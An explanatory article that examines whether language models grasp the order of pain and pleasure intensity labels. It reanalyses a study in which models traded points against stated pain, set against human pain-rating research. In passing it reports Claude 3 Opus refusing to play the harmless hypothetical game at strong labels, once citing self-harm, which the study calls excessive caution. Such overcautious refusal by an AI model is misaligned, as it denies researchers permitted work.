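# Do language models understand intensity labels in questionnaires and choice tests?

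## Intensity labels and what it takes to understand them

Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fill in questionnaires and choose between options described in words. Some researchers use those choices to study what the models appear to prefer. A common design keeps most of the description fixed and varies one intensity label, so that an option brings "mild" pain in one prompt and "intense" pain in the next. The researcher then counts how often the model chooses that option, but can infer a preference from the counts only if the model ranks the labels in the order the researcher intended.

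A model may not understand which intensity labels are stronger. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a game in which the option worth the most points also carried a stated degree of pain. Cohere's Command R+ took the points when the pain was weak and gave them up when it was strong, up to and including "extremely intense" pain. At "excruciating" pain, it took the points again. The model may rank excruciating pain as less bad than extremely intense pain, but Keeling and colleagues favour the explanation that it did not recognise "excruciating" as the stronger word.

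### Labels, orders and intensifiers

An intensity label is a word or phrase for how strong something is. The pain game used eight: extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense and excruciating. They are listed here in their intended order, which is the ranking from weakest to strongest that the researcher assumes. Labels with an order but no fixed distances between them form an ordinal scale. With school grades, for example, an A is better than a B and a B is better than a C, but the letters alone do not fix the size of either gap.

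Intensity labels can appear in an experiment as stimulus labels or as answer options. A stimulus label describes the outcome on offer, as "extremely intense" does in the pain game, where the model replies with a digit. If the model misreads this label, it responds to a different outcome from the one the researcher meant to offer. An answer option, such as "somewhat agree", is one of the labels the model must choose from to reply. A model that misreads these labels may understand the outcome correctly but still choose the wrong point on the scale.

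Four of the eight pain labels contain "very" or "extremely", intensifiers that strengthen the meaning of the word after them. "Mild" means little pain, so extremely mild pain is weaker than mild pain, just as an extremely cheap coat costs less than a cheap one. "Extremely" therefore has no fixed place on the scale and appears in both the weakest label and the second strongest. Kennedy and McNally argue in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that the interpretation of a degree word depends on the adjective it modifies, in particular on whether the adjective's scale is open or closed and whether its standard is absolute or shifts with context.

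In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), the psychologist Norman Cliff looked for a numerical "law of word mixture" for pairs such as "very" plus an adjective. According to the summary in Tabach's *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Cliff's later paper, *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can behave as stable multipliers of the intensity that people perceive in an adjective.

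If "extremely" works as a multiplier, it moves a word like "mild" in the right direction only when the scale has the right zero. With invented numbers, let "extremely" multiply by 1.5. If zero is a neutral midpoint, with "mild" at −1 and "intense" at +1, then "extremely mild" lands at −1.5 and "extremely intense" at +1.5, which is the intended order. If zero means no pain, with "mild" at 1 and "intense" at 3, then "extremely mild" lands at 1.5, wrongly above "mild". A reader who knows that "extremely" means "a lot more" but overlooks the adjective's direction will make this mistake.

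### Ranking, spacing and use

"Understanding the labels" can refer to at least three abilities. The first is ranking, where the model sorts the eight labels from weakest to strongest after seeing them in shuffled order. The second is spacing, where it places the labels at sensible distances, so that "very intense" is closer to "extremely intense" than to "mild". The third is use, where it makes a choice based on the order of the labels even though the prompt doesn't mention ordering.

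A model may have one of these without the others. When Tabach had Claude Haiku 4.5 turn words of degree into budget shares, stronger words mostly brought larger shares, but "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all brought the same share. The order was roughly right and the spacing was poor, although it is hard to say how poor without a human comparison. A model might also sort all eight pain labels correctly but fail to use them in a game, reacting only to the word "pain". A correctly sorted list is therefore good evidence that a model can rank the labels, but only indirect evidence about how they affected its choice.

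### A simple model of the choice

A little notation helps to show what choice rates can settle. Let L be a label. The language model reads L as some strength s(L). That strength has a disvalue u(s), a number for how heavily it counts against the option, and the points at stake have a value g. Then

P(avoid) = F(u(s(L)) − g)

where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, for instance the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Nothing in the formula requires the model to feel anything, or to compute s and u as separate steps. The letters are bookkeeping for the researcher.

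Suppose that s rises at every step of the intended order and that u rises with s. F rises as well, so the avoidance rate can only go up along the scale. This is a monotonic response, meaning that the choice rate never changes direction as the intended intensity rises. In a reversal, a stronger label produces the response expected of a weaker one. Small dips may be sampling noise, which a statistical test can assess, but a real reversal means that at least one of the assumptions is false.

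Several failures can produce the same dip. Command R+ may have read "excruciating" as something weak, which would be an error in s. It may have read the word correctly but given that much pain less weight, which would make u strange but not impossible. Keeling and colleagues point out that pain has some favourable associations in ordinary language, such as pushing oneself through hard exercise. Something outside the formula may also have affected the choices. Claude 3 Opus, another model in the same study, often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense" but rarely when it was "excruciating", and refusals count as avoidance in the statistics regardless of how strong the model takes the label to be.

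Choice rates measure only the combined quantity u(s(L)), so a kink in s with a smooth u fits the data as well as a kink in u with a smooth s. Telling these apart requires a separate measurement of s. A comprehension check is meant to provide one by testing, outside the choice task, whether the model reads the labels in the intended order.

A flat response, the same choice rate at every intensity, is even weaker evidence about s. If the eight labels have disvalues from 1 to 8 and g is 4.5, the logistic curve yields avoidance rates from about 3% at the weakest label to 97% at the strongest. If g is 20 instead, avoidance stays below one in 100,000 at every label. Fifty runs per label would then almost certainly show a flat line at zero, even though s has not changed. Avoidance can also be flat at the high end. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity, and Keeling and colleagues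 allow that safety training may have imposed an overriding rule against pain that hides a graded representation.

A monotonic response also does not prove that the model reads every label correctly. A system that treated any label containing "mild" as weak and any label containing "intense" as strong would produce a rising curve without distinguishing "very" from "extremely".

### How people order pain words

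How people use the words on a scale is the only available standard for judging whether a model misreads it. Pain is a convenient case because clinicians have measured it with words and numbers for decades.

On a numeric scale, the patient picks a number, usually from 0 to 10. *Measuring pain intensity in older patients* labels the ends "no pain" and "worst pain imaginable". On a verbal rating scale, the patient picks from a list of words ordered by strength. *The utility and validity of pain intensity rating scales* gives a six-step list, numbered 0 to 5: "no pain", "very mild", "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "very severe". "Very mild" ranks below "mild", as the rule for intensifiers requires.

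Numbering the words adds the assumption that the steps between them are equal, and *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* notes that the numbers are sometimes used to tell respondents this. People do not seem to understand the words as equally spaced. In *The quantification of pain* (1982), 116 people placed common pain terms on a visual analogue scale, a plain line that people mark to show an amount. Terms that shared a value on an ordinal scale differed in meaning on the line. Number scales have a similar weakness. *Pain-Track* argues that they force ratings into a linear form although nobody knows whether each unit corresponds to the same change in sensation.

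The closest human data for the pain game's labels come from Hoeppli, Thurston and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a computerized 2D rating scale for continuous and simultaneous evaluation*, who tested ranking and spacing separately. Thirty-two healthy adults first sorted cards, each with a pain phrase on it, from least to most intense. Most of them reproduced the order of an established clinical scale. The exception was "slightly intense" and "strong", which slightly more than half of the participants swapped. The participants then squeezed a handgrip as hard, or held a button for as long, as each phrase seemed to warrant. Hoeppli and colleagues calibrated these responses against the same people's responses to lines of known length and arrived at a relative magnitude for each phrase. Six of the eight labels in the pain game have a value:

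| Label | Relative magnitude of pain | Step up from the previous label |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely mild | no value | – |
| Very mild | 0.53 | – |
| Mild | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Moderate | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| Intense | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| Very intense | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Extremely intense | 2.60 | 0.41 |
| Excruciating | no value | – |

The labels fall in the intended order, but the steps between them are unequal, with the widest between "moderate" and "intense". "Very" lowers "mild" by about 30% and raises "intense" by about 21%, as it should. Thirty-two people is a small sample, and one pair at the bottom of the full list is in the wrong order, with "very weak" (0.37) below "faint" (0.43). But the ranking of these six labels looks reliable, partly because older work agrees with it. Gracely and Kwilosz (1988), in *The Descriptor Differential Scale*, used the same twelve phrases in an order measured in an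 earlier experiment, which also had "very mild" below "mild" and "extremely intense" at the top.

Group averages hide a good deal of disagreement about how intense a word is. In *Hospitalized patients quantify verbal pain intensity descriptors* (2019), 248 inpatients placed 26 pain words on a line from 0 to 100. "Distressing" had a median of 55.3 with a standard deviation of 24, so one patient could easily use "distressing" for pain that another would call "horrible". Patients gave much the same values when asked again, so each person seems to have a fairly stable scale of their own. A model that spaces the words differently from the human average has therefore not necessarily misunderstood them, and it is fairer to test whether the model puts them in the right order.

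Some people also fail to use the words in order. Gracely and Kwilosz had 91 dental patients compare their own pain with each of the twelve phrases, one and two hours after having a wisdom tooth removed. A patient who reads the phrases correctly should judge the pain to be further above "faint" than above "mild", and so on as the phrases get stronger. Sixteen of the 91 gave answers that strayed too far from the group's pattern or from their own earlier answers, and 26 did so on a parallel list of unpleasantness words. Inattention, pain and misunderstanding could all have contributed. It would be odd to require a language model to use a verbal scale perfectly when roughly one patient in six fell short even on the pain phrases.

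### The McGill Pain Questionnaire

Agreement is weaker for words that describe the kind of pain along with its strength. The McGill Pain Questionnaire, from the 1970s, has 78 adjectives in 20 categories, and patients pick at most one from each category. The words in a category supposedly name the same sensation at different strengths, and each has a score, such as 1 for "tiring" and 2 for "exhausting".

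Stern (2021), in *Tipping the Scales*, tested those orders against about 28 million words of spontaneous writing from three online forums for people in pain. She searched for phrases that show which of two adjectives is stronger. Someone who writes that a pain is "annoying but not unbearable", for example, is treating "unbearable" as the stronger word. In a series of this kind, which linguists call a Horn scale, the stronger term implies the weaker one, and a speaker who uses the weaker one suggests that the stronger one does not apply. The search yielded 81 pairs of a weaker and a stronger adjective. Only eight fell within a single McGill category, so Stern chained pairs together. If "aching" is weaker than "tingling" and "tingling" is weaker than "hurting", then "aching" is weaker than "hurting".

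The chains predicted 17 relationships within the questionnaire's categories. Ten agreed with its order, four contradicted it, and three were undecided. In one contradiction, "hot" came out stronger than "burning" in the forum posts. Leaving out the undecided cases, Stern reports a p-value of 0.098 against chance agreement, which is weak evidence, and an exact two-sided binomial test on ten out of fourteen gives about 0.18. The method probably explains some of the contradictions and undecided cases, because people also write "X but not Y" about opposites and about different sensations, and "sharp" and "dull" appeared in both orders. The study gives some support to the questionnaire's orders, but it is also a reason not to treat any published list of pain adjectives as settled.

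### Is "excruciating" worse than "extremely intense"?

This problem doesn't affect most of the pain game's scale, because seven of its eight labels are built from "mild", "moderate" and "intense". The eighth, "excruciating", has no intensifier to show where it falls on the scale, so a reader has to know what the word means.

People rate "excruciating" as very intense. The hospital inpatients gave it a median of 94.6 out of 100, against 87.8 for "horrible", and they disagreed about it far less than about the words in the middle. In *Identifying Severity Levels Associated with Commonly Used Pain Descriptors*, 72 people rated the words they used for their own pain, and "excruciating" averaged 9.4 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.6 for "stabbing". The clinical handbook *Acute Pain Management* also puts "excruciating or agonising" at the top of a typical verbal scale and converts it to 10.

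None of this ranks "excruciating" against "extremely intense". "Extremely intense" is the top label in the lists used by Gracely and Kwilosz and by Hoeppli and colleagues, and neither list includes "excruciating". The relative magnitudes from the handgrip task have no fixed maximum, so one cannot convert 2.60 to a 0 to 100 scale for comparison. Human ratings of the two phrases side by side are hard to find. Ordinary usage favours the intended order, since "extremely intense but not excruciating" sounds natural and "excruciating but not extremely intense" sounds like a mistake, but this is an intuition about English, not a measurement. The two may also be close in intensity. In the interviews for *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, one patient used "excruciating" to explain what "very severe" meant.

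If people ranked "excruciating" and "extremely intense" side by side, then, a fair number might call it a tie or swap them, as they did with "slightly intense" and "strong". A near-tie would make it reasonable for a model to avoid excruciating pain slightly less often than extremely intense pain. But Command R+ gave the points absolute priority once the pain was "excruciating", which a near-tie would not justify. That response belongs at the mild end of the scale, and none of these ratings puts "excruciating" there.

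## The points-and-pain game in which the reversals appeared

Keeling and colleagues found Command R+ returning to the points at "excruciating" pain when they tested whether language models trade off stated pain and pleasure against another goal. They were not looking for problems with labels. Developers have since replaced all nine models in the study, so it describes a past generation. The results are still worth reading closely because the doubt about intensity labels started with them and the supplementary tables list the choices at every label.

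The method comes from research on animals. Daria Zakharova, a co-author of the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* that researchers give an animal a dilemma, such as whether to get food or avoid pain, and observe what it decides. Keeling and colleagues cite an experiment by Elwood and Appel (2009), in which hermit crabs abandoned a poor shell at an average shock of 15 volts but kept a good one until 17.7 volts. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the quality of the shell. An advantage of using a similar test on a language model is that researchers don't need to ask the model what it feels.

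### The game

Under the rules in the prompt, the model must choose 1, 2 or 3, replying with a single digit, and receives that many points. Its goal is to get as many points as possible. In the pain version, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of" pain at a stated intensity. In the pleasure version, choosing 2 also brings a momentary feeling of pleasure.

Option 3 therefore always earns the most points, one more than option 2. Option 1 never makes sense, since option 2 earns more points and is at least as good on pain and pleasure. The one-point difference between options 2 and 3 stays the same throughout, and only the description of the feeling changes from prompt to prompt.

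Keeling and colleagues used two scales to describe the feeling, one verbal and one numeric. The verbal scale for pain used the eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The pleasure scale had the same first seven labels and ended with "exhilarating". They stopped at eight because more labels would have been hard to tell apart. The numeric scale ran from 1 to 10, following the ratings that clinicians use, and in the pain prompt they defined 0 as no pain and 10 as the worst pain imaginable.

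The numeric version is easier to understand because a model that reads "7" also gets an explanation of which end of the scale is the strong one. In the verbal version, the model sees only a single label, such as "very intense", without any indication that there are seven others or where this one ranks among them.

The nine models were Command R+, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, 405b and 8b. Each model played 50 times at each intensity, or 400 runs on each verbal scale and 500 on each numeric one. The temperature, which controls how random the replies are, was set to 1, so each model sampled from its own probabilities unchanged. A script read the digit from each reply, and a person judged replies with more than one digit. Refusals to play went into a fourth category.

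In a control version that didn't mention pain or pleasure, each of the nine models chose option 3 in all 50 runs. They could all follow the rules and pursue the points, so the departures from option 3 in the main experiment come from the added sentence about pain or pleasure.

However, all 50 runs at each label used the same prompt. They measure quite precisely how often a model picks each option with that wording, but not how much the result would change with a different one. Keeling and colleagues expect the point at which a model switches to change with the prompt.

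### Numbers and words compared

To test whether stronger feelings changed the choices, Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's runs on each scale. If p is the probability of choosing option 3 and x is the intensity, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x

The slope β₁ measures how fast the model gives up the points as the intensity rises, and its exponential is the odds ratio. For Command R+ and numeric pain, β₁ is −1.46 and the odds ratio is 0.23, so each one-unit increase in pain intensity multiplies the odds of taking the points by 0.23. Every response other than option 3, including option 1 and refusals, counts as not taking the points.

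The switch point, −β₀/β₁, is the intensity at which p equals one half. The supplementary tables list β₁ but not β₀. However, β₀ follows from the slope and the counts, because a fitted logistic curve predicts the same total number of option 3 choices as the data contain. Each cell in the table below gives the slope and, in brackets, the switch point calculated this way. The verbal labels are numbered 1 to 8 in their intended order, and "none" means the slope was not statistically significant.

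| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 (2.9) | too steep to estimate (between 3 and 4) | none | none |
| Command R+ | −1.46 (6.0) | −0.55 (7.2) | −0.32 (4.1) | −0.98 (4.8) |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 (3.2) | −0.76 (below 1) | −1.04 (5.4) | −0.89 (5.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 (below 1) | none | −1.00 (below 1) | −1.08 (3.2) |
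| Llama 3.1 405b | −0.86 (above 10) | none | −0.38 (above 10) | none |
| Llama 3.1 8b | −0.11 (below 1) | none | none | −0.11 (below 1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | none | none | −0.33 (above 10) | −0.82 (5.5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | none | none | none |
| PaLM 2 | none | none | none | none |

A switch point below 1 or above the top of the scale means that the fitted curve never crosses one half within the range tested. For example, GPT-4o mini mostly avoided numeric pain even at level 1. It still took the points in 14 and 15 runs at the two lowest levels, but almost never at higher levels.

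The regression slope was significant for six of the nine models when pain was given as a number, but for only two when it was given in words, or three counting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model took the points in all 50 runs at each of the three mild labels, in 9 runs at "moderate" and in none at the stronger labels. This drop is so sharp that the regression has no finite best slope. The model's result is the cleanest in the study and shows no reversal at "excruciating".

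Llama 3.1 405b showed the largest difference between the verbal and numerical scales. It took the points in all 400 runs of the verbal pain game, including those with "excruciating" pain. On the numerical scale, it began to give up points at level 6, and it avoided the pain in 18 of 50 runs at level 9 and 16 of 50 at level 10. It seems that sufficiently bad pain could make it forgo a point, but no word on the list did.

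GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. It accepted pain of 1 and 2 out of 10 in 98 of 100 runs, but "extremely mild" pain in only 5 of 50. The numeric prompt mentions the worst pain imaginable, which may make a 2 look small. GPT-4o mini did the opposite with pleasure, taking a pleasure of 1 out of 10 in 45 runs and "extremely mild" pleasure in one. Keeling and colleagues decline to compare the two scales quantitatively because the scales have different numbers of steps, and it would be unwise to convert labels into numbers from these data. But the number of steps alone can't explain why two descriptions that a person would probably call similar led the same model to nearly opposite choices.

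Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 have no significant slope on any scale. Gemini, which always avoided pain, always took the points over pleasure, and PaLM 2 did the same with a few exceptions. Llama 3.1 8b has two shallow but significant slopes, although its choices were erratic. At every intensity, it chose the pointless option 1 between 1 and 17 times out of 50. Keeling and colleagues suggest that a model this small could not represent the game once pain or pleasure was added.

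By their count, four models (Command R+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) made at least one real trade-off, choosing points in most responses at low intensities and choosing against them in most responses at high ones. Only Command R+ did this for both feelings on both scales, and it also produced the most striking reversal.

### Choices by label

The regressions place the labels in their intended order before fitting anything, so a reversal has to be found in the raw counts. These are the choices in the verbal pain game for the three models whose behaviour Keeling and colleagues single out, out of 50 runs per label:

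| Pain label | Command R+: option 2 | Command R+: option 3 | Claude 3 Opus: option 2 | Claude 3 Opus: option 3 | Claude 3 Opus: refused | GPT-4o: option 2 | GPT-4o: option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely mild | 5 | 43 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Very mild | 0 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 11 |
| Mild | 0 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 4 |
| Moderate | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Intense | 0 | 50 | 49 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
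| Very intense | 45 | 5 | 43 | 0 | 7 | 49 | 0 |
| Extremely intense | 49 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 38 | 50 | 0 |
| Excruciating | 0 | 49 | 46 | 0 | 4 | 49 | 0 |

And in the verbal pleasure game:

| Pleasure label | Command R+: option 2 | Command R+: option 3 | Claude 3 Opus: option 2 | Claude 3 Opus: option 3 | Claude 3 Opus: refused | GPT-4o: option 2 | GPT-4o: option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely mild | 8 | 42 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
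| Very mild | 4 | 46 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mild | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Moderate | 2 | 48 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Intense | 31 | 19 | 0 | 11 | 39 | 35 | 15 |
| Very intense | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 47 | 3 |
| Extremely intense | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Exhilarating | 41 | 9 | 0 | 31 | 17 | 23 | 27 |

Some rows add up to fewer than 50 runs. GPT-4o chose option 1 once at "very intense" pain and once at "excruciating" pain, and Claude 3 Opus chose it twice at "exhilarating" pleasure. A few of Command R+'s pain runs are missing from every category without explanation, but there are at most two per label, which is too few to matter.

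### Command R+ and "excruciating" pain

Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain in all 49 recorded runs but took the points at "excruciating" pain in all 49. This reversal is too large to be sampling noise.

Keeling and colleagues note that this makes the trade-off "imperfect". The regression still gives a significant negative slope because seven of the eight labels mostly follow the expected pattern. But its switch point of 7.2 is just above "extremely intense", a label at which the model never took the points.

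With the numeric prompt, Command R+ avoided pain of 9 and 10 out of 10 in all 100 runs, so it did not generally treat the worst pain as acceptable. If it had read "excruciating" as close to 10, it would presumably have avoided that too. This suggests that it misread the word rather than valued extreme pain oddly. However, the two prompts differ in more than the intensity, and a model might respond to "excruciating" for reasons unrelated to how strong it takes the pain to be.

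### Command R+ and "extremely mild" pleasure

The second anomaly is at the weak end of the pleasure scale. Keeling and colleagues report that Command R+ preferred the pleasure most often at "extremely mild" and returned to the points at "mild", and they conclude that the model treats extremely mild pleasure as more pleasurable than mild pleasure. Their wording makes the effect sound larger than it was. The model chose the pleasure in 8 of 50 runs at "extremely mild", the highest count among the labels up to "moderate", but in 31 runs at "intense" and all 50 at each of the next two labels.

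The difference between 8 runs at "extremely mild" and none at "mild" is probably real, though, with a p-value of about 0.006 on Fisher's exact test. "Very mild" falls in between with 4. We would expect this order from a reader who overlooks that "very" and "extremely" make "mild" weaker. The pain game contains a weaker sign of the same mistake, which Keeling and colleagues do not discuss. Command R+ avoided "extremely mild" pain in 5 runs, then did not avoid pain in any run until the level reached "very intense".

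But the numeric pleasure game contains a similar bump. Command R+ chose the pleasure in 29 runs at level 1, but in only 12 at level 2 and 13 at level 3, and it did not pass 29 again until level 5. The drop from 29 to 12 has a p-value of about 0.001. Level 1 contains no intensifier to misread, so something else must have led the model to choose the weakest pleasure so often. Perhaps the prompt's phrase "pleasure ranked 1" suggested first place. Whatever the cause, it may also have affected the verbal game, so the 8 runs at "extremely mild" are weaker evidence of a misread label than they first appear.

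### GPT-4o and "exhilarating" pleasure

GPT-4o's choices in the pleasure game were close to ideal for seven labels. It took the points in every run up to "moderate", then chose the pleasure in 35, 47 and 50 runs at the next three labels. At the top label, "exhilarating", it chose the pleasure in 23 runs and the points in 27. When intensity was given as a number instead, it chose a pleasure of 10 out of 10 in 47 runs.

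Keeling and colleagues offer two explanations. Safety training may have led the model to associate exhilarating pleasure with something unsafe, or the model may not have registered what "exhilarating" means.

The paper does not mention that other models moved in the same direction. Command R+, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, like GPT-4o, never took the points at "extremely intense" pleasure. At "exhilarating", Command R+ took them in 9 runs, GPT-4o mini in 3 and Claude 3 Opus in 31. GPT-4o mini's change could easily be chance, but the others could not. Since models from three companies reversed at the same word, the word itself may be the cause. "Exhilarating" describes a kind of pleasure as well as an amount, and it is not obvious that people would rank an exhilarating pleasure above an extremely intense one, so the intended order is less certain here than it is for "excruciating" pain.

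### Claude 3 Opus and its refusals

Claude 3 Opus refused to play the pleasure game in 39 of 50 runs at "intense", 48 at "very intense" and all 50 at "extremely intense", but only 17 at "exhilarating". Some of the refusals mentioned addictive substances, so the model appears to have associated strong pleasure with harm. In the pain game, too, refusals rose to 38 of 50 at "extremely intense" and fell to 4 at "excruciating". In one of those refusals, the model said it would not encourage self-harm, even hypothetically.

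The paper gives two accounts of what Claude 3 Opus did at "excruciating" pain. In one, it goes back to option 2. In the other, it chooses option 1 in 46 of 50 runs, which Keeling and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. If the second account is right, there may be no reversal. Option 1 is further from the painful option and earns the fewest points, so the model may have chosen it because it took "excruciating" to be worse than "extremely intense", as intended.

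The supplementary table shows that Claude 3 Opus did not retreat further. At "excruciating" pain, the model chose option 1 in no runs and option 2 in 46, and it refused in 4. The results section is consistent with this. It describes the model as choosing option 2 whenever it played, which is correct except for a single run. The figure of 46 in the conflicting passage is the option 2 count, apparently read from the wrong column.

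The paper also gives inconsistent refusal rates, with 78% and 76% for "extremely intense" pain and 8% and 4% for "excruciating" pain. The counts are 38 and 4 out of 50, so the correct rates are 76% and 8%. The 78% probably includes the one run in which the model took the points, and the 4% appears to be the number of runs written as a percentage. In the discussion of pleasure, the main text mistakenly repeats the verbal scale's odds ratios for the numeric scale. The supplementary tables are the safer source throughout.

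Keeling and colleagues conclude from the fall in refusals that Claude 3 Opus takes "extremely intense" pain to be more painful or dangerous than "excruciating" pain. The corrected counts remove one objection to this, but the results on the numeric scale raise another. Claude 3 Opus refused none of the 500 numeric pain runs, including the 50 with the worst imaginable pain. It refused one of the 500 numeric pleasure runs, compared with 154 of the 200 runs at the top four pleasure labels. If refusal depended on how strong the model took the feeling to be, the model should have refused at 10. Refusal seems instead to have depended on particular words, perhaps because "extremely intense" resembles text that the model had learned to decline. In that case, the drop at "excruciating" is weak evidence of how the model ranks the two labels.

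The refusals also distort the statistics. Claude 3 Opus has one of the steeper slopes when pleasure is described in words (−0.82, p < 0.001), and Keeling and colleagues list it among the models with graded sensitivity to pleasure. But it never chose the pleasure option in those 400 runs, and the slope comes almost entirely from refusals. When pleasure was given as a number, the model did not choose the option with the most points in 22 of 500 runs, and in 20 of those it chose option 1, which offers no pleasure.

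### The authors' hypothesis

Keeling and colleagues hypothesise that most of these anomalies arose because the models were "failing to register the intended semantic differences between scale items". On this view, GPT-4o may have misread "exhilarating" as Command R+ misread "excruciating".

The hypothesis is plausible, and the numeric results strengthen it for Command R+ at "excruciating" pain. The evidence is weaker in the other cases. The bump at the weak end of the pleasure scale also occurs with digits, Claude 3 Opus's refusals do not follow intensity, and GPT-4o may have avoided exhilaration for some other reason. A model might also be able to rank the labels correctly but respond to some other association of the word.

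The choice data are not enough to decide between these possibilities without a separate comprehension check, and Keeling and colleagues did not report one. They did not ask any model to sort the eight labels, say which of two was stronger, or rate one on the numeric scale.

### Sentience and later work

The game was designed to contribute to tests for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Keeling and colleagues do not claim to have found sentience. They argue that some models have fine-grained representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate, but leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself or involve any feeling. They regard language models as "investigation priorities", which deserve further research, but not as "sentience candidates", which require evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience and enough understanding to design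 precautions. Both terms come from Jonathan Birch, a co-author of the paper.

They also do not count inconsistent trade-offs as evidence against such representations, because they expect a language model to have separate abilities that appear with some prompts and not with others. This caution about negative results is reasonable, but it makes the positive claim harder to test, since a smooth trade-off curve supports a graded representation and an irregular one does not count against it.

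No published replication seems to repeat all four versions of the game on the same nine models. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes itself as a direct extension, but it tests trade-offs specific to AI systems instead, so it cannot show whether the reversals at "excruciating" and "exhilarating" would recur. A later rerun of the pain game used Gemma, a Google model with public weights, so researchers could examine its internal activations as well as its choices.

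## Explanations for the reversals

Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models missed the differences between the labels, but other explanations fit some of the same choices. A model might misread a label, value the outcome in an unexpected way, or respond to something in the wording other than intensity. A simpler possibility is that the reversals are noise. The explanation may differ from one model to another.

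### Sampling error

Each choice rate in the pain game comes from about 50 runs. If a model's true probability of choosing an option is p, the standard error, or typical distance between the observed rate and p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/50)

The standard error of the observed rate is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 7.1 percentage points. At p = 0.9 it is about 4 points. The observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so even at p = 0.5 it will rarely be off by more than 14 points. The difference between two labels' rates has a standard error of up to 10 points because both rates vary.

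Chance can explain small reversals. GPT-4o accepted "extremely mild" pain in 5 runs and "very mild" pain in 11, even though "extremely mild" is the lower intensity. The difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17).

Chance can't explain why Command R+ took the points in none of 49 runs at "extremely intense" pain and in all 49 at "excruciating" pain. If the true rate p were the same for both labels, the probability of this result would be p⁴⁹(1 − p)⁴⁹, which is at most (1/4)⁴⁹, or about 3 in 10³⁰. GPT-4o's change at "exhilarating" pleasure, from 0 runs to 27, has a p-value of about 1 in 10 billion.

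The bump at the weak end of Command R+'s pleasure scale is less certain. Its p-value was 0.006, but the study contains 288 pairs of neighbouring intensities. If choices varied between runs at every intensity, chance could produce one or two differences that large. Many models gave the same answer in every run, which lowers the expected number, but 8 runs out of 50 still seem weak evidence for a real effect.

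### The model does not know the order

Language models learn what words mean largely from the words around them, and words of very different strength can appear in nearly identical sentences. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, make this point about "always" and "never". The same could be true of pain words, so a model might learn that "excruciating" describes pain without learning how much.

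If Command R+ accepted "excruciating" pain because it misjudged the word's strength, the mistake would have to be large. It accepted "intense" pain in every run but "very intense" pain in only 5, so it would have to rank "excruciating" below "very intense", at least two places too low.

A model that doesn't know the order of the labels should make the same mistake when asked to rank them outside the game. If it ranks "excruciating" highest instead, ignorance of the order is a poor explanation for its choices. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) similarly separated knowledge from use when they tested GPT-4 and other models on adjectives such as "likely" and "certain". They tested whether the models knew which word was stronger and, separately, examined the inferences people draw when a speaker chooses the weaker one.

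### The intensifier misleads the model

*Beyond Mimicry* says the pain study by Keeling and colleagues found that models treated "extremely mild" as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". This was one reason the paper replaced the pain labels with other outcomes. But Keeling and colleagues don't blame the intensifier, and "severe" is too strong a word for the behavior of a model that chose extremely mild pleasure in 8 of 50 runs.

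In their pain data, Command R+ avoided verbally described pain in 99 runs, all of them with "very" or "extremely" in the label. At the four labels without an intensifier (mild, moderate, intense and excruciating), it took the points in every recorded run. If the model needs an intensifier to treat pain as strong, that would explain why it accepted even "excruciating" pain. But the pattern has exceptions. Command R+ never avoided "very mild" pain, and in the pleasure game it often gave up points for "intense" and "exhilarating" pleasure, neither of which has an intensifier.

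Older language models handled these adverbs badly. Lorge and Pierrehumbert tested BERT and RoBERTa, early models that fill in missing words. They measured how each adverb changed the models' internal representation of an adjective, for example from "hard" to "very hard", and averaged the change over 40 adjectives. They compared the direction of this average change with the direction from the bottom of the scale to the top. For eight adverbs of degree, from "hardly" to "completely", the resulting order had a rank correlation of only 0.32 to 0.64 with the intended order, depending on the model. When the models had to guess a missing adverb, they favoured "not" and "very" whatever the original word was, apparently because those words are common.

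*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) found a more basic error in the models BERT, DeBERTa and T0. All three tended to accept that if a rod is big, it is also very big.

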